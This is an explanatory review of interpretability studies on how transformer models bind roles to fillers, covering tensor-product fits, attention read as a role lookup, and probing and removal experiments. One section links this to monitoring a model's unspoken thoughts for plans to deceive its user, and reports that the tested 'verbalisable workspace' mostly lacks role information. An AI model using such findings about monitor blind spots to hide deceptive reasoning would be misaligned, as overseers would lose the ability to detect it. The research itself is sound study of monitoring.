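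The fit treats every filler as either fully present or absent, so it can't show whether models also bind fillers at different strengths. McCoy and colleagues leave weighted fillers and roles to future work. All the major vector-symbolic codes are also special cases of the formula. So is the code in *Order by Scale* if its weights depend only on position, because the roles "first" and "second" can be the numbers 0.7 and 0.3. A good fit therefore shows that fillers and roles combine systematically, but not whether the roles differ in direction or in strength.

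Even Qin and colleagues' sum is compatible with the formula, because if every filler and role has an extra constant entry of 1, their product also contains each of them on its own. The two studies also agree on where information is. McCoy and colleagues found that editing a word's own vectors was usually almost enough to change its identity, but they had to edit the vectors of other tokens too to change its role.

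### Attention as a lookup of roles and fillers

A transformer must also retrieve what it has bound. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets attention as an approximate vector-symbolic architecture. In this interpretation, keys stand for roles, values stand for fillers, and a query is used to look up the filler of a role. The residual stream adds up the results. The analogy works best if the keys are nearly perpendicular and each head attends to few tokens. Dhayalkar describes the work as a conceptual synthesis, so this mapping is a proposed interpretation of the architecture.

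Qin and colleagues located this information by removing it. They replaced selected keys or values with their averages over many texts with different names, which erases the names but keeps the structure. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of the first half of the layers and the values of the second half, but they failed with the opposite arrangement.

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the models therefore seem to look up Beth's role from her name, find the mother's role and then look up the name that belongs to it. The last step fits Dhayalkar's analogy, in which the role is the key and the filler, here a name, is the value. The first step reverses this, with the name as the key and the role as the value, so names and roles can each be on either side of the lookup.

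The two kinds of lookup use separate parts of the model's memory, and the researchers could edit one without the other. In one experiment, they replaced the values that lead from Alice's role to her name with those for Daisy. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother. These answers are inconsistent, which suggests that the model does not store "Alice is Beth's mother" as a single fact that it uses in both directions.

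The analogy also implies that mixed attention is a fault. If a query for the helper returns 0.7 of Alice and 0.3 of Bob, a vector-symbolic code would discard the 0.3 as interference. The toy model in *Order by Scale* uses this mixture to record the order.

### A part of the vector that mostly lacks roles

Binding may be present in a model but missing from the part of the vector that a researcher examines. This matters for proposals to monitor a model's unspoken thoughts, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested one such proposal, which concerns a small part of the residual stream called the verbalisable workspace. A tool called the J-lens gives each vocabulary word a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. A vector's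 workspace content is its best approximation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions (16 in this test), with no negative weights.

The researchers trained linear probes to identify who acted in sentences where, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the last token. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned |
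|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Vector without the workspace content | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random part with as many dimensions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace content | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The workspace content was a slightly worse source than a random part of the same size, and more flexible probes didn't change this. The ban on negative weights might partly explain this, because it would discard a role that a model stores as a negative value along a word's direction.

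The high scores for the whole vector are also limited to pairs of people in the probe's training data. When Dawlah and colleagues tested probes on a new pair, accuracy at the last token fell to 0.283, well below chance, which they attribute to the set-up of the test. At the token for the person, accuracy was between 0.594 and 0.644. The vectors clearly separate "the doctor treated the nurse" from the reverse, but no probe direction for "the one who acts" worked well across all pairs.

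Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the binding by pushing vectors along a fitted role direction. In the two Gemma models, this shifted who the model said had acted. But pushing along the direction of someone not in the sentence changed the binding score about as much. It is hard to conclude much from this because a separate check of the editing method, swapping one person's identity for another's, failed on all three models. The pushes may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

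The removal experiment gave a different result for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma. Deleting the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token lowered its accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 per cent. Its margin on role questions shrank by 27.5 percentage points more than its margin on questions that only required recalling who was present. Deleting a random part of the same size had almost no such effect. Qwen showed no comparable damage.

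In the smaller Gemma model, the extra loss at the same token was nearly as large, at 27.3 points. Dawlah and colleagues don't count it because the two kinds of question already differed in difficulty for that model before the removal. Its result is therefore better described as unclear than negative. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the clearest case, is also the only instruction-tuned model of the three. Repeating the removal on its base version would show whether the tuning matters.
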